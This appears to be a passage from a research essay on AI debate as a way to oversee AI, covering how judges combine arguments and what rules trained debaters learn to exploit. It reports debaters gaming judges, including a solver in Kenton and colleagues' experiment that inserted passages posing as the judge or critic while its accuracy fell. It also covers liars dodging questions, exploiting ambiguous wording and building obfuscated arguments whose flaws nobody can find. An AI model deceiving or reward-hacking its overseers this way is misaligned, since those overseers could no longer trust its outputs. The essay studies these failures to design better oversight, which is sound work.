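In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, for instance that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and could cite reference sources. After each of the three rounds, the judge could question either side or point out problems.

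Over 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single consultant, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views benefited most from having a second debater. Their final accuracy was 71.1% after debates and about 56% after consultancies. The consultant talked them out of a correct answer in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions, while they gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of their debates. Among sceptics, the gap in accuracy between the two methods was 4.7 points, too small to rule out chance.

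A judge who asks questions partly determines which arguments the debaters give. One who doubts side A may ask it three questions and get three more arguments in reply. In the transcripts, sides with more arguments would then tend to lose even if every argument had helped them, much as weak appeals tend to contain more issues. A reanalysis of these debates for dilution would have to separate the arguments debaters volunteered from those the judge asked for, or use only the first round.

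Unlike the other two experiments, the one by Rahman and colleagues had each person judge several debates, nearly nine on average. They have released their data, so a researcher could check whether some people lean towards averaging the arguments and others towards judging by the best one. When everyone judges only once, a population split evenly between these two rules looks the same as one in which everyone mixes them. Nine verdicts are too few to classify a single person with confidence, but they could show how much people differ. Judges also wrote a justification for each final answer, which might help to identify the arguments they took seriously.

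### Earlier debates over hidden texts

The older experiments asked judges reading-comprehension questions about long stories they couldn't read, so that the debaters knew something the judges didn't. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of this work, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates of one or two turns did not help people answer such questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used human debaters and found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters had the full text. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and their human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, compared with 76% after consultancy and 60% without help.

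One-turn debates like those of Parrish and colleagues would be the simplest to analyse, because each side presents one set of arguments and nobody attacks it. They are also the least like the debates that AI developers want to use. Khan's team has already reused Michael and colleagues' longer transcripts by giving them to an AI judge. But in those debates the debaters could reply to each other, so any measure of an argument's strength would have to account for the opponent's response to it.

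Khan and colleagues' debates are the most promising of the three for a reanalysis. The team released the transcripts and more than 6,000 human judgements. Debaters supported their arguments with quotations from the story, and the software marked which ones were genuine, so researchers could count and rate the quotations. However, the team enforced strict word limits after finding that AI judges favoured longer arguments, which kept the two sides' cases about the same length. As with the 100-word turns, most of the useful variation would be in quality.

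Khan and colleagues checked by hand cases in which people reached the wrong verdict in these debates, and attributed about two thirds of them to poor choices of quotation by the debater with the correct answer. Weak quotations may have diluted a good case, or the debater may never have quoted the best passage, which could also lead a judge who goes only by the strongest argument to the wrong verdict. An experiment could test these explanations by adding the best passage to one copy of a losing case, removing the worst passage from another, and comparing how many verdicts each change wins.

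### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

All these proposed experiments would be much cheaper with AI judges. A model can judge a debate thousands of times, with each argument removed in turn. But it is hard to know whether the results would apply to people.

Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges too, and the results vary a great deal from model to model:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
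|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly without the debate, so it had less room to improve their answers and more room to mislead them. In the averaging model, their starting impression carried much more weight than a human reader's. That alone could make a model look resistant to dilution, or to any persuasion.

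The researchers tried to make the models more like uninformed people by instructing them to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 mostly became more entrenched in the assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. By contrast, the accuracy of people who started with a false general belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds for good enough reasons, so the models' results may partly reflect how each one interpreted its instructions.

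When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time, and a copy in the majority only 8.2%. A minority copy changed its answer more often when it was correct than when it was incorrect. As with human juries, the models could have been influenced by either the number of supporters or the number of arguments. Discussion did improve the judgments of seven-member panels made up of different models with different assigned personalities.

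Rahman and colleagues had more success with imitation, giving AI judges detailed personas based on particular kinds of people and their beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for the same kind of AI judge without a persona. The higher accuracy is good for oversight but not for predicting human verdicts, because a judge eight points more accurate than the people it imitates must sometimes decide differently from them. The judge without a persona was about as accurate as people on average, but it could still have made quite different mistakes.

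Liu and colleagues' filter also allows a comparison between people and AI models. In the altered debates that passed it, the six models moved about 25% of their verdicts towards the altered side, while people's verdicts shifted by 8.6 points. For verbosity alone, the figures were 26% and 11.1 points. The filter inflates the models' figures because it discarded debates that moved none of the models. Still, people shifted in the same direction as the models, by roughly a third as much. Liu and colleagues planned a formal comparison between human and AI judges but dropped it, though the data for one are available.

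In a larger comparison, *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), 23 models rated 631 opening speeches from debates. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how good an opening it was. Models with at least seven billion parameters generally ranked the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. For five of the strongest model judges, the average score for each source of speeches correlated with the human average at between 0.85 and 0.92.

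But the models spread their scores differently than people did. One large model scored speeches by human experts at about 4, as people did, but scored speeches by the early language model GPT-2 at about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. The researchers suggest that strong AI judges exaggerate the gap between good and bad speeches. Part of the difference may come from averaging 15 human ratings, which smooths out extreme opinions.

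This matters for dilution because the measured size of the effect depends on the gaps between scores, not just their order. Suppose people give a strong speech a 4 and give it a 3.5 when weak arguments are added, while a model gives the two versions a 4 and a 2. Both rank the original speech higher, but the drop is four times as large in the model's scores. If both give the opponent's speech a 3, the version with weak arguments still wins with human judges but loses with the model.

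Sternlicht and colleagues' speeches could help to identify how people combine arguments. Two of the sources are programs that strung together arguments written by people, so their speeches are close to plain sets of arguments, with little structure or style to influence the ratings. Researchers could have new readers rate each argument separately, then check whether a speech's 15 ratings follow the mean, the total or the highest of its argument ratings. They would need to allow for length and for poor flow between arguments. These are also opening speeches, which no opponent answers, and the ratings measure speech quality, not change of belief.

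The models in that benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and the way newer ones space their scores may be closer to people's or further from it. Before substituting a model for human judges, an experimenter could test it on cases where human results already exist, such as Obermaier and Koch's health check or the lists of drug side effects. A model that reproduced both the losses from very weak arguments and the gains from moderate ones would be a reasonable tool for choosing which debates to show to people. If a developer plans to use a model as the judge in training, however, the way that model combines arguments will shape the debaters, even if people combine them differently.

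## What each rule rewards a debater for doing

Most experiments on combining rules keep the arguments fixed and measure how judges respond. When an AI debater is trained, the judge stays fixed and the debater learns to submit whatever wins. If the judge follows one of the four simple rules, we can calculate what the debater would learn to submit. The results for the four rules below are calculated from invented argument strengths, while the findings on trained models, which come last, are observations.

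Suppose side A can submit any combination of its four arguments (8, 2, 2 and 2) against B's single argument of 5.

| Judge's rule | A's best selection | A's score | Score with one more argument of strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | the strong argument alone | 8 | 5 |
| Going by the maximum | any that includes the strong argument | 8 | 8 |
| Adding | all four | 14 | 16 |
| Counting | all four | 4 | 5 |

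### Silence, padding and exaggeration

An averaging judge rewards A for leaving out its three weak arguments. In a debate about whether a town should build a bypass, A would mention the lives the bypass would save but not the quieter streets, shorter journeys and lower fuel bills. Those omitted benefits may all be real, and the town would want to weigh them.

If A does list them, B gains by dwelling on the worst. If B's attention makes the judge give one weak argument five times its usual weight, A's mean falls from 3.5 to 2.75, although B hasn't refuted anything. A thorough refutation could even help A, because A's mean rises to 4.0 if the judge drops the refuted argument altogether. (Dropping the useless items also ended dilution in Kemmelmeier's experiments.) B would do better to refute the strong argument, but may be unable to if that argument is sound.

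Once A has learned to leave out its weak arguments, B has none to dwell on. Each side then submits only its best argument, and the averaging judge reaches the same verdicts as a judge who goes by the strongest argument. Dilution would disappear from the debates, though the judge would be just as prone to it, and a researcher reading the transcripts wouldn't see what A had left out. If the judge's average includes an undecided starting impression, A can submit a few more arguments without hurting its case, but only those that score above the current verdict.

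A counting judge rewards A as much for rewording an old argument as for finding a new one. An adding judge can reward A more for several weak arguments than for a strong one when there is a word limit, though it seems fairer than a counting judge. For example, if the strong argument takes 100 words and each weak one takes 20, A could use a 100-word limit to score 8 with the strong argument or 10 with five weak ones, assuming it could find five.

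If the judge counts only each side's strongest argument, A does best by putting all its effort into making one argument sound stronger. If B exaggerates its argument from 5 to 9, it beats A's strongest argument, which scores 8. A judge who added up the scores and had heard all four of A's arguments would still decide for A, 14 to 9. A judge who counts only the strongest argument also ignores accumulated evidence, so twelve weak but independent arguments count for no more than the strongest of them, even when Bayes' rule would give the twelve together more weight than one strong argument.

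### When honesty is a handicap

An honest debater can use only true arguments, while a dishonest one can also invent false ones. Suppose the honest side has three true arguments, each equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 10. Suppose also that falsehoods are harder to make convincing, so the nine arguments the dishonest side invents have strengths from 0 to 6.

| Judge's rule | What the debaters submit | Honest side wins |
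|---|---|---|
| Counting | everything | never |
| Adding | everything | about 5% of the time |
| Going by the maximum | everything, or only their best | 84% |
| Averaging | only their best | 84% |
| Averaging | honest side everything, dishonest side only its best | about 41% |

The honest debater does worst here when the judge counts arguments or adds up their strengths, because it runs out of true arguments while its opponent can keep making them up. The last two rows show that when the judge averages instead, an honest debater does well if it tells the truth selectively but loses more than half the time if it tells the whole truth.

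The ranking reverses when the truth depends on many small facts. Suppose the honest side has twelve true arguments of strength 2 and the dishonest side has one made-up argument of strength 5. The honest side wins 24 to 5 before a judge who adds up strengths and 12 to 1 before one who counts arguments. It loses 2 to 5 if the judge averages strengths or goes by the strongest argument. So none of the four rules favors the honest side on every kind of question.

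The ceiling of 6 on inventions is also an assumption, and it may be wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. Yet in side-by-side comparisons, their arguments against their own beliefs got higher quality ratings, especially for clarity and relevance. These debates were about subjective questions, so they don't show how well a model can argue for a false factual claim.

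Even debaters who cannot lie can choose what to reveal, and so mislead a judge who counts arguments. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) shows this with a small model. In an example adapted from the paper, an expert has written five reports, one for each weekday, on which of two television channels was better that day. You want the channel that won on most days, but a friend who favours channel A has time to quote only two reports. If any two reports in A's favour persuade you, you choose wrongly in ten of the 32 possible sets of results, those in which A won on exactly two days.

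You would do better to accept two reports only if both cover the first three days or both cover the last two. If A won on three or more days, your friend can always find such a pair. You then choose wrongly in only four cases. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that this is the best possible result when only one side speaks, and that you can do better still by letting the other side answer.

### Learning without a theory of the judge

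A debater can learn to suit the judge's rule without knowing what the rule is. Suppose the judge averages, and A submits its strong argument alone in half its debates and all four arguments in the other half. It wins 60% of the first kind and 50% of the second. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the odds that A submits the strong argument alone by the ratio of the two win rates, which is 1.2. A then does so in 86% of debates after ten rounds and 97% after twenty.

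*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this to a program finding a bug in its own software, except that the bug is in the human judge. Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will lead a model to find and exploit that source's flaws unless the developers add something to prevent it.

### The cost of a reply

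The main objection to this analysis is that each debater has an opponent. If A pads its case with weak or false arguments, B can refute them, and A will learn to leave them out. Debate relies on this process, which requires a capable opponent and an attentive judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that adding an untrained critic helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues point out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

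B also needs enough words to refute A's claims. Suppose each side has 300 words, a weak claim takes 20 words and a refutation takes 60. A makes fifteen claims of strength 2. B uses 120 words on one argument of strength 8 and the other 180 to refute three of A's claims. The judge then ignores those three claims, which leaves twelve.

| Judge's rule | A's twelve claims | B's argument | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
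| Averaging | 2 | 8 | B |
| Going by the maximum | 2 | 8 | B |
| Adding | 24 | 8 | A |
| Counting | 12 | 1 | A |

To win before the adding judge, B would have to refute twelve of the claims in 15 words each, fewer than A needed to make each one. Longer debates don't help, because if both limits double and B finds a second strong argument, A still leads three to one, with 48 points to 16.

B shouldn't reply to A at all under this judge. A refutation takes 60 words and removes 2 points from A, while a new weak claim takes 20 words and earns B 2 points. Two debaters trained by an adding or counting judge would therefore tend to stop answering each other, and the judge would lose the scrutiny that debate is meant to provide. An honest B would be at a further disadvantage if it ran out of true claims. Replying would become worthwhile if several of A's claims shared a flaw and B could refute them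 together.

A debater gains little by piling on weak points if the judge averages the strength of the arguments or goes by the strongest one. A judge prone to dilution is hard to overwhelm this way because weak points lower the judge's overall assessment.

Human debaters have been in this position for decades in policy debate, an American format in which the affirmative side proposes a policy and the negative side opposes it. Judges commonly penalize a side that fails to answer an argument, so debaters began speaking extremely fast to fit in more arguments, a practice known as spreading. The timetable adds to the pressure because the negative side gives two speeches in a row midway through the debate. DebateUS's *The Basic Structure of Policy Debate* describes these as a 13-minute block, followed by an affirmative reply of only five minutes. Debate Central, a University of Vermont site, advises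 the two negative speakers to cover different issues and tells the affirmative speaker to answer all of them.

Debate Central advises the negative side to use its next speech to select the winning issues and persuade the judge on them. This makes a long list of arguments useful even when the judge counts only the strongest one. The negative side can raise ten arguments, see which one the other side answered badly, and drop the rest.

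Spreading shows that people adapt to such a rule, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary judges, who may not follow the convention. Strength also matters in human debates. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) found that winners used significantly more strong arguments than losers, as we would expect under any rule that gives credit for each strong argument.

Some AI debates have adopted the convention. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tells debaters that they must address every major opposing argument and that dropped arguments count as conceded. Irving and colleagues wanted the opposite. If one exposed flaw is enough to win, B needs only 60 words to defeat all fifteen claims, so A has a strong reason not to make them.

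That rule also puts honest debaters with many modest arguments at a disadvantage. If each of twelve true arguments has an independent 5% chance of containing a slip, the debater has a 46% chance of making at least one and losing the whole case. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is harder to apply when a strong case combines several weak pieces of evidence, and they thought only experiments could show whether such debates work.

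False arguments may also be harder to produce than these calculations assume. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with human debaters in which the dishonest debater often took longer to write a speech. The researchers withheld each speech until both were ready so that the delay wouldn't reveal who was lying. But a word limit doesn't penalize a debater for taking longer to think, and a language model needs very little time to do so.

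### What trained debaters did

Kenton and colleagues tested some of this in a mathematics experiment with debaters that had learned from verdicts. They compared three formats: the solver's answer alone, the answer with the critic's attack on it, and the answer and attack with the solver's rebuttal. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct.

Without a critic, the solver improved at first, but later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to include passages written as if they came from the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

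With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and did not collapse afterwards, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic did make bad arguments less rewarding, in line with the objection. In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level. In mathematics, at least, it seems to have been easier to win by solving the problem than by arguing for a wrong answer.

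The critic's own behaviour was less encouraging. It was told to name the single error that made the answer wrong, ignore minor issues and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded that the solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem. A prompt that asked instead for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour. So telling a critic to give one decisive argument may not work if the reward favours something else.

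The quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but they sometimes won a few. Since the critic's reward was its share of the votes, each vote added 0.125. If only the majority verdict had counted, a single vote would usually have added nothing. So a combining rule can affect what a debater learns even if it hardly ever changes who wins. If dilution lost A one vote in eight, that would be enough to teach A to drop its weak arguments.

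Kenton and colleagues don't need the critic to be honest, because after training they keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Honesty may also be harder to learn. When they trained critics on the correct answers, one learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but another made only slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth.

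The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts stayed accurate longer with each added turn, from one to three. The critic mostly bluffed, and the solver's rebuttals also became more aggressive, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal. The solver was nearly as accurate with the weakened judge and three turns as with the standard judge and two. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a third turn didn't help because the judge was already performing well.

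Other evidence on rebuttals is mixed. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions to each of ten coding problems and keeping the one most likely to win. With no critic, this raised the solver's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed the effect, and adding a rebuttal increased accuracy further. But in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, where critics could agree with the solver, rebuttals made no difference. Those debaters were not competing to win, so there may have been fewer misleading criticisms to rebut.

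Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also found that debaters can learn to exploit a judge, even while the accuracy of the proposed answers improves.

These experiments confirm that training teaches a debater to do what its judge rewards, but they don't show which rule the judge uses to combine arguments. A mathematical solution is a chain of steps, so rejecting it for one real error isn't dilution. The effects derived for the four rules, such as a debater staying silent when its judge averages, still need to be tested. Researchers could train the same debater with four artificial judges, each programmed to follow one rule, and count how many arguments it learns to submit to each.

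## Debate rules that reward the strongest argument

Training teaches a debater to do whatever the judge rewards, but the designer of the debate decides what the judge evaluates. Some rules reduce the dispute to a single claim, so the judge doesn't have to combine several arguments. Other rules allow several arguments but limit their number, or use a formula to combine them.

### Following a single line of argument

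Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments about a question as a tree, in which each answer branches into reasons, each reason into objections, and so on. Nobody could read the whole tree, so a debate follows one path through it. They compare this to Go, where the best first move depends on every possible continuation, but an amateur can watch one game between two experts and see who wins.

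A strict version goes like this:

1. Side A states an answer and a few claims that together imply it.
2. Side B picks the one claim it considers false.
3. A defends only that claim, by giving smaller claims that imply it.
4. B again picks one, and they continue until the claim in dispute is small enough for the judge to check.
5. The judge decides that claim alone, and whoever is right about it wins the debate.

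*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with prime numbers. Debater A falsely claims that there are nine primes up to 20, five of them up to 10. Debater B disputes the count of five. A then says that two of those five lie between 5 and 10, and B disputes that count too. The judge only has to check the numbers between 5 and 10 and can ignore the rest.

A debater loses the whole debate if one flaw is exposed, so A is safer giving only its strong argument. The judge then has no weaker arguments to average with it. A also can't change its position later. In the holiday debate, the Alaska debater loses if it answers the case for Bali by proposing Hawaii instead. This rules out the policy debater's tactic of raising ten arguments and keeping whichever one the other side answers worst.

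A single line of argument works best when one side has made a mistake. It helps less when true considerations support opposite conclusions. If the bypass would save lives but destroy a wood, neither side has a false claim to expose, and the judge still has to decide which matters more, comparing 8 with 5 instead of 3.5 with 5.

For conclusions that rest on several weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that B can attack a weak point only if A has overstated it. These statements need careful scoring. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) give the example of a claim with a 98% chance of being true. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, a debater who says 99.99% beats an honest one 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore propose a scoring rule that rewards accuracy.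 If each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome, the honest one averages −0.10 and the overconfident one −0.18, because the overconfident debater scores much lower in the two debates where the claim is false.

The 2018 proposal included one experiment, with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, three chosen by an honest debater and three by a liar. Given six random pixels instead, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The honest debater won 74.4% of games when the liar could settle on a false digit during the game, and 88.9% when the liar had to name it at the start. This is good evidence for making debaters commit to an answer, but weaker evidence for following one line of argument, because the classifier still combined all six pixels.

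### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues ran debates between people at OpenAI in 2019, using puzzles from a physics book. When the debaters could talk freely, the debates didn't work reliably, even with smart judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them or steered attention elsewhere.

So the team imposed a structure much like the five steps above. Each side gave two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and the judge decided the last and narrowest dispute. Judges also assumed that at least one debater was completely honest, so a debater caught in a lie should lose. Barnes and colleagues thought that detecting a lie could be much easier than weighing the overall strength of each side's arguments, which exposes a judge to dilution.

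Liars then turned to ambiguous wording. In the example with primes, "between 5 and 10" may or may not include 5. If it does, there are two such primes, 5 and 7, but A has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the only one is 7. A can wait to see which part B attacks and then choose the meaning that avoids the objection. In the physics debates, the ambiguous phrase was "the displacement due to the iceberg", which could include or exclude the air trapped in the ice.

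Cross-examination prevents this evasion. B questions a copy of A that was saved when A made the claim, so the copy has no information about where B will attack. If the copy answers that 5 is excluded, B disputes the number of primes. If it answers that 5 is included, B disputes how A's claims fit together. If several copies give different answers, B shows the judge the contradiction. The judge doesn't see the questioning, so it doesn't add to what the judge has to read.

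Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team devised substitutes, such as having a teammate answer after reading only the earlier part of the debate. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists replicating the benefit of cross-examination with people as future work.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Following one line of argument works only if B knows which claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know contains a mistake, but neither can find it. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

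Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its prime factors. A liar can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one to attack could factor the number. The liar can keep splitting each claim into claims about smaller ranges, and almost every small claim that the judge checks will be true.

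If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false, a judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. To have a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 950 steps. The debate looks almost the same to the judge when an honest debater makes a sound argument of 1,000 steps and the opponent insists that there is a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might recognise the trick with RSA-2048. They worried more about physics, where they could construct such arguments for every question they studied. Honest arguments were also long, and when judging the smallest claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

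They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small or would take many flaws to overturn. Separate arguments for one conclusion can meet the second condition. Suppose A has twelve independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and B has one with a ratio of 2. Any four of A's arguments outweigh B's, so B deserves to win only if at least nine of A's are worthless. If nine are, checking one at random finds a bad one 75% of the time. In a chain of twelve steps with one false step, checking one step at random finds the error only 8% of the time. Independent weak arguments may therefore be easier for a debate to verify than a long chain, even though they dilute a strong argument in a reader's mind.

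### Probabilities instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that B only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. The prover, A, answers the question, and the estimator, B, gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. A breaks the problem into smaller claims.
3. B gives probabilities for those claims.
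4. A picks one claim and says whether B's probability for it is too high or too low. They then repeat the process with that claim.
5. At the end, a person judges the last claim. A gains if B's probability was wrong in the direction A named, and gains more the further off it was.

A also earns smaller rewards during the debate for correctly pointing out that B's probabilities in one round are inconsistent with those in the previous round.

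Suppose A hides one false claim among 1,000 and neither side can find it. B can give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true while holding that the argument as a whole fails. Whichever claim A picks is almost certainly true, so B is off by only 0.1 percentage points and A gains almost nothing from the obfuscation.

But B can also defeat an honest argument by being slightly doubtful about many claims. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only if the argument is stable. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each supporting claim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of flipping between true and false, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of flipping. A lower $\rho$ means a more stable argument. This definition corrects one in an earlier preprint that made the main theorem wrong.

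Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies of a drug found that it works. If two thirds did, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. The same reasoning gives the other rows in this table, in which a failed argument counts for nothing:

| What the conclusion rests on | What must fail to overturn it | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of twelve steps | 1 of 12 | 12 |
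| Twelve arguments with ratio 1.2, against one with ratio 8 | 1 of 12 | 12 |
| Two thirds of all studies, when a majority is needed | a quarter of the favourable studies | 4 |
| Twelve arguments with ratio 1.2, against one with ratio 2 | 9 of 12 | 1.3 |

Many small supports therefore suit this protocol if they clearly outweigh the other side. If they only just outweigh it, they are as fragile as a chain. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with $\rho$ raised to the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, three rounds need about 1,700 debates for a $\rho$ of 12 and about 2 for a $\rho$ of 1.3. When an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, but an honest estimator can still beat a dishonest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the protocol as needing stability to be useful but not to be safe.

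Giving many supports at once also raises the bound on B's computation, by a factor of about 50 million when going from four claims per round to twelve. A could group its twelve arguments and debate the groups first, but that adds rounds.

Repetition doesn't easily produce stability, because repeated estimates can share a mistake. If eleven independent estimates are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time. But if a shared mistake makes all eleven wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong at least that often. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, argues that a prover can supply evidence with this kind of shared weakness, and that no check available to the judge would distinguish it from independent evidence. UK AISI lists the whole protocol as untested and proposes trying it with human participants.

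### When the judge can check only part of a case

The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein ask which rules serve a listener who has time for only a few pieces of a case. In the example with two television channels, you choose wrongly in at least four of the 32 possible cases if A's friend quotes two reports and nobody answers. You can do better by hearing one report from A's friend and one from B's. You choose A unless B's friend can give one of these answers:

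| Day that A's friend cites | Answers that defeat it |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

You still read only two reports, but you are now wrong in just three cases: when A won on only Monday and Tuesday, on only Wednesday and Thursday, or on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

Under this rule, the strength of a reply depends on the argument it answers. Thursday's report defeats Wednesday's but not Monday's, although every day counts equally. Glazer and Rubinstein found that people also judge replies this way. After an argument about Bangkok, people found a reply about Manila more persuasive than one about a more distant city, perhaps because citing a distant city suggests that the speaker had no closer example. A debate rule could give B credit only for answering A's argument,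 so that B gains nothing by adding unrelated arguments.

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a single speaker whose request depends on two aspects, of which the listener can check only one. Suppose each aspect is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, and the listener should accept the request if the two values add up to at least 1. A listener who checks one aspect at random and accepts if it is at least 1/2 is wrong 25% of the time. Letting the speaker choose which aspect to show doesn't help if the threshold stays at 1/2, because the speaker shows the better one. If the threshold is raised to 2/3, the listener is wrong 17% of the time.

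Judging a case by its best argument can work well if the judge sets a high enough bar. But the remaining errors favor cases with one good argument over cases with several moderate ones. For example, the judge rejects a speaker with 0.6 on both aspects, who deserves acceptance, and accepts a speaker with 0.7 and 0.1, who doesn't.

*Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) explains that the listener gains nothing in this model by announcing the bar and promising to keep to it, because the best rule is also a sensible response to whatever the speaker shows. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study the general problem of choosing a rule for two debaters whose arguments the judge can verify, including how hard the best rule is to compute.

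### Four simpler rules

A designer may want something easier to run than these protocols. The table shows how four simple rules handle two cases when the judge would otherwise average the strengths of each side's arguments. In the first case, A has arguments of strength 8, 2, 2 and 2, as before. In the second, A has twelve independent arguments of strength 2. B has one argument of strength 5 in both cases. If independent arguments add up, A should win both.

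| Rule | A has 8, 2, 2, 2 | A has twelve arguments of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None, and A gives everything | loses 3.5 to 5 | loses 2 to 5 |
| At most three arguments, and A gives three | loses 4 to 5 | loses 2 to 5 |
| At most one argument | wins 8 to 5 | loses 2 to 5 |
| Each side's declared best argument decides | wins 8 to 5 | loses 2 to 5 |
| Separate scores, highest counts | wins 8 to 5 | loses 2 to 5 |
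| Separate scores, added up | wins 14 to 5 | wins 24 to 5 |
| Instruction to go by the strongest, if the judge obeys | wins 8 to 5 | loses 2 to 5 |

A cap on the number of arguments removes dilution only if the cap is one. Caps are mainly useful against padding. Barnes and colleagues capped both claims and characters but did not compare different caps, so nobody knows which number works best. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* analyses how a cap affects the judge's error when the judge adds up independent evidence. Each debater reveals its strongest evidence, and the error depends on the evidence left out. In the second case, a judge who adds would decide for B by 5 to 4 under a cap of two, but for A by 6 to 5 under a cap of three.

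The same analysis suggests a more flexible limit. If debaters give their strongest evidence first, each argument can be no stronger than the one before it. If B's latest argument has strength 1 and B has four turns left, B can gain at most 4 more points. The judge can stop once A's lead is too large for B to overcome, after accounting for A's remaining evidence.

If A declares its best argument, its weak ones can stay in the transcript without counting. The closest evidence comes from the drug advertisements, where printing the serious side effects in large red type eliminated dilution. A has to declare its best argument before B replies, or it could wait to see which one survived. In training, A may also learn to declare whichever argument is hardest to check, so B still needs a chance to attack that argument.

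If judges score each argument separately, the designer rather than the judges decides how to combine the scores. Different judges could score different arguments, so that none sees the whole set. Adding the scores is the only rule in the table that gets both cases right, but it adds up small scoring errors too. If judges give a worthless argument 0.5 instead of 0, fifteen worthless arguments score 7.5 and beat B's 5. Ignoring every score below 3 would prevent that, but would throw out all twelve of A's honest arguments. The formula must also discount overlap between arguments, or A will submit one argument in twelve wordings.

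Nobody appears to have tested separate scoring in debates. *When does debate help a weak judge?* proposes something close to it for mathematics, where each item in a marking scheme would be a claim the judge can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that splitting a task helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. It adds that experts may disagree about the parts too, for example about how much one experiment matters.

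The easiest rule to try is an instruction to the judge, which seemed to remove dilution in Schulz's experiment. It relies on the judge to recognise the strongest argument and ignore the rest. Asking judges to justify their verdicts may make the instruction less effective, since accountability made dilution worse in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment.

### One good objection

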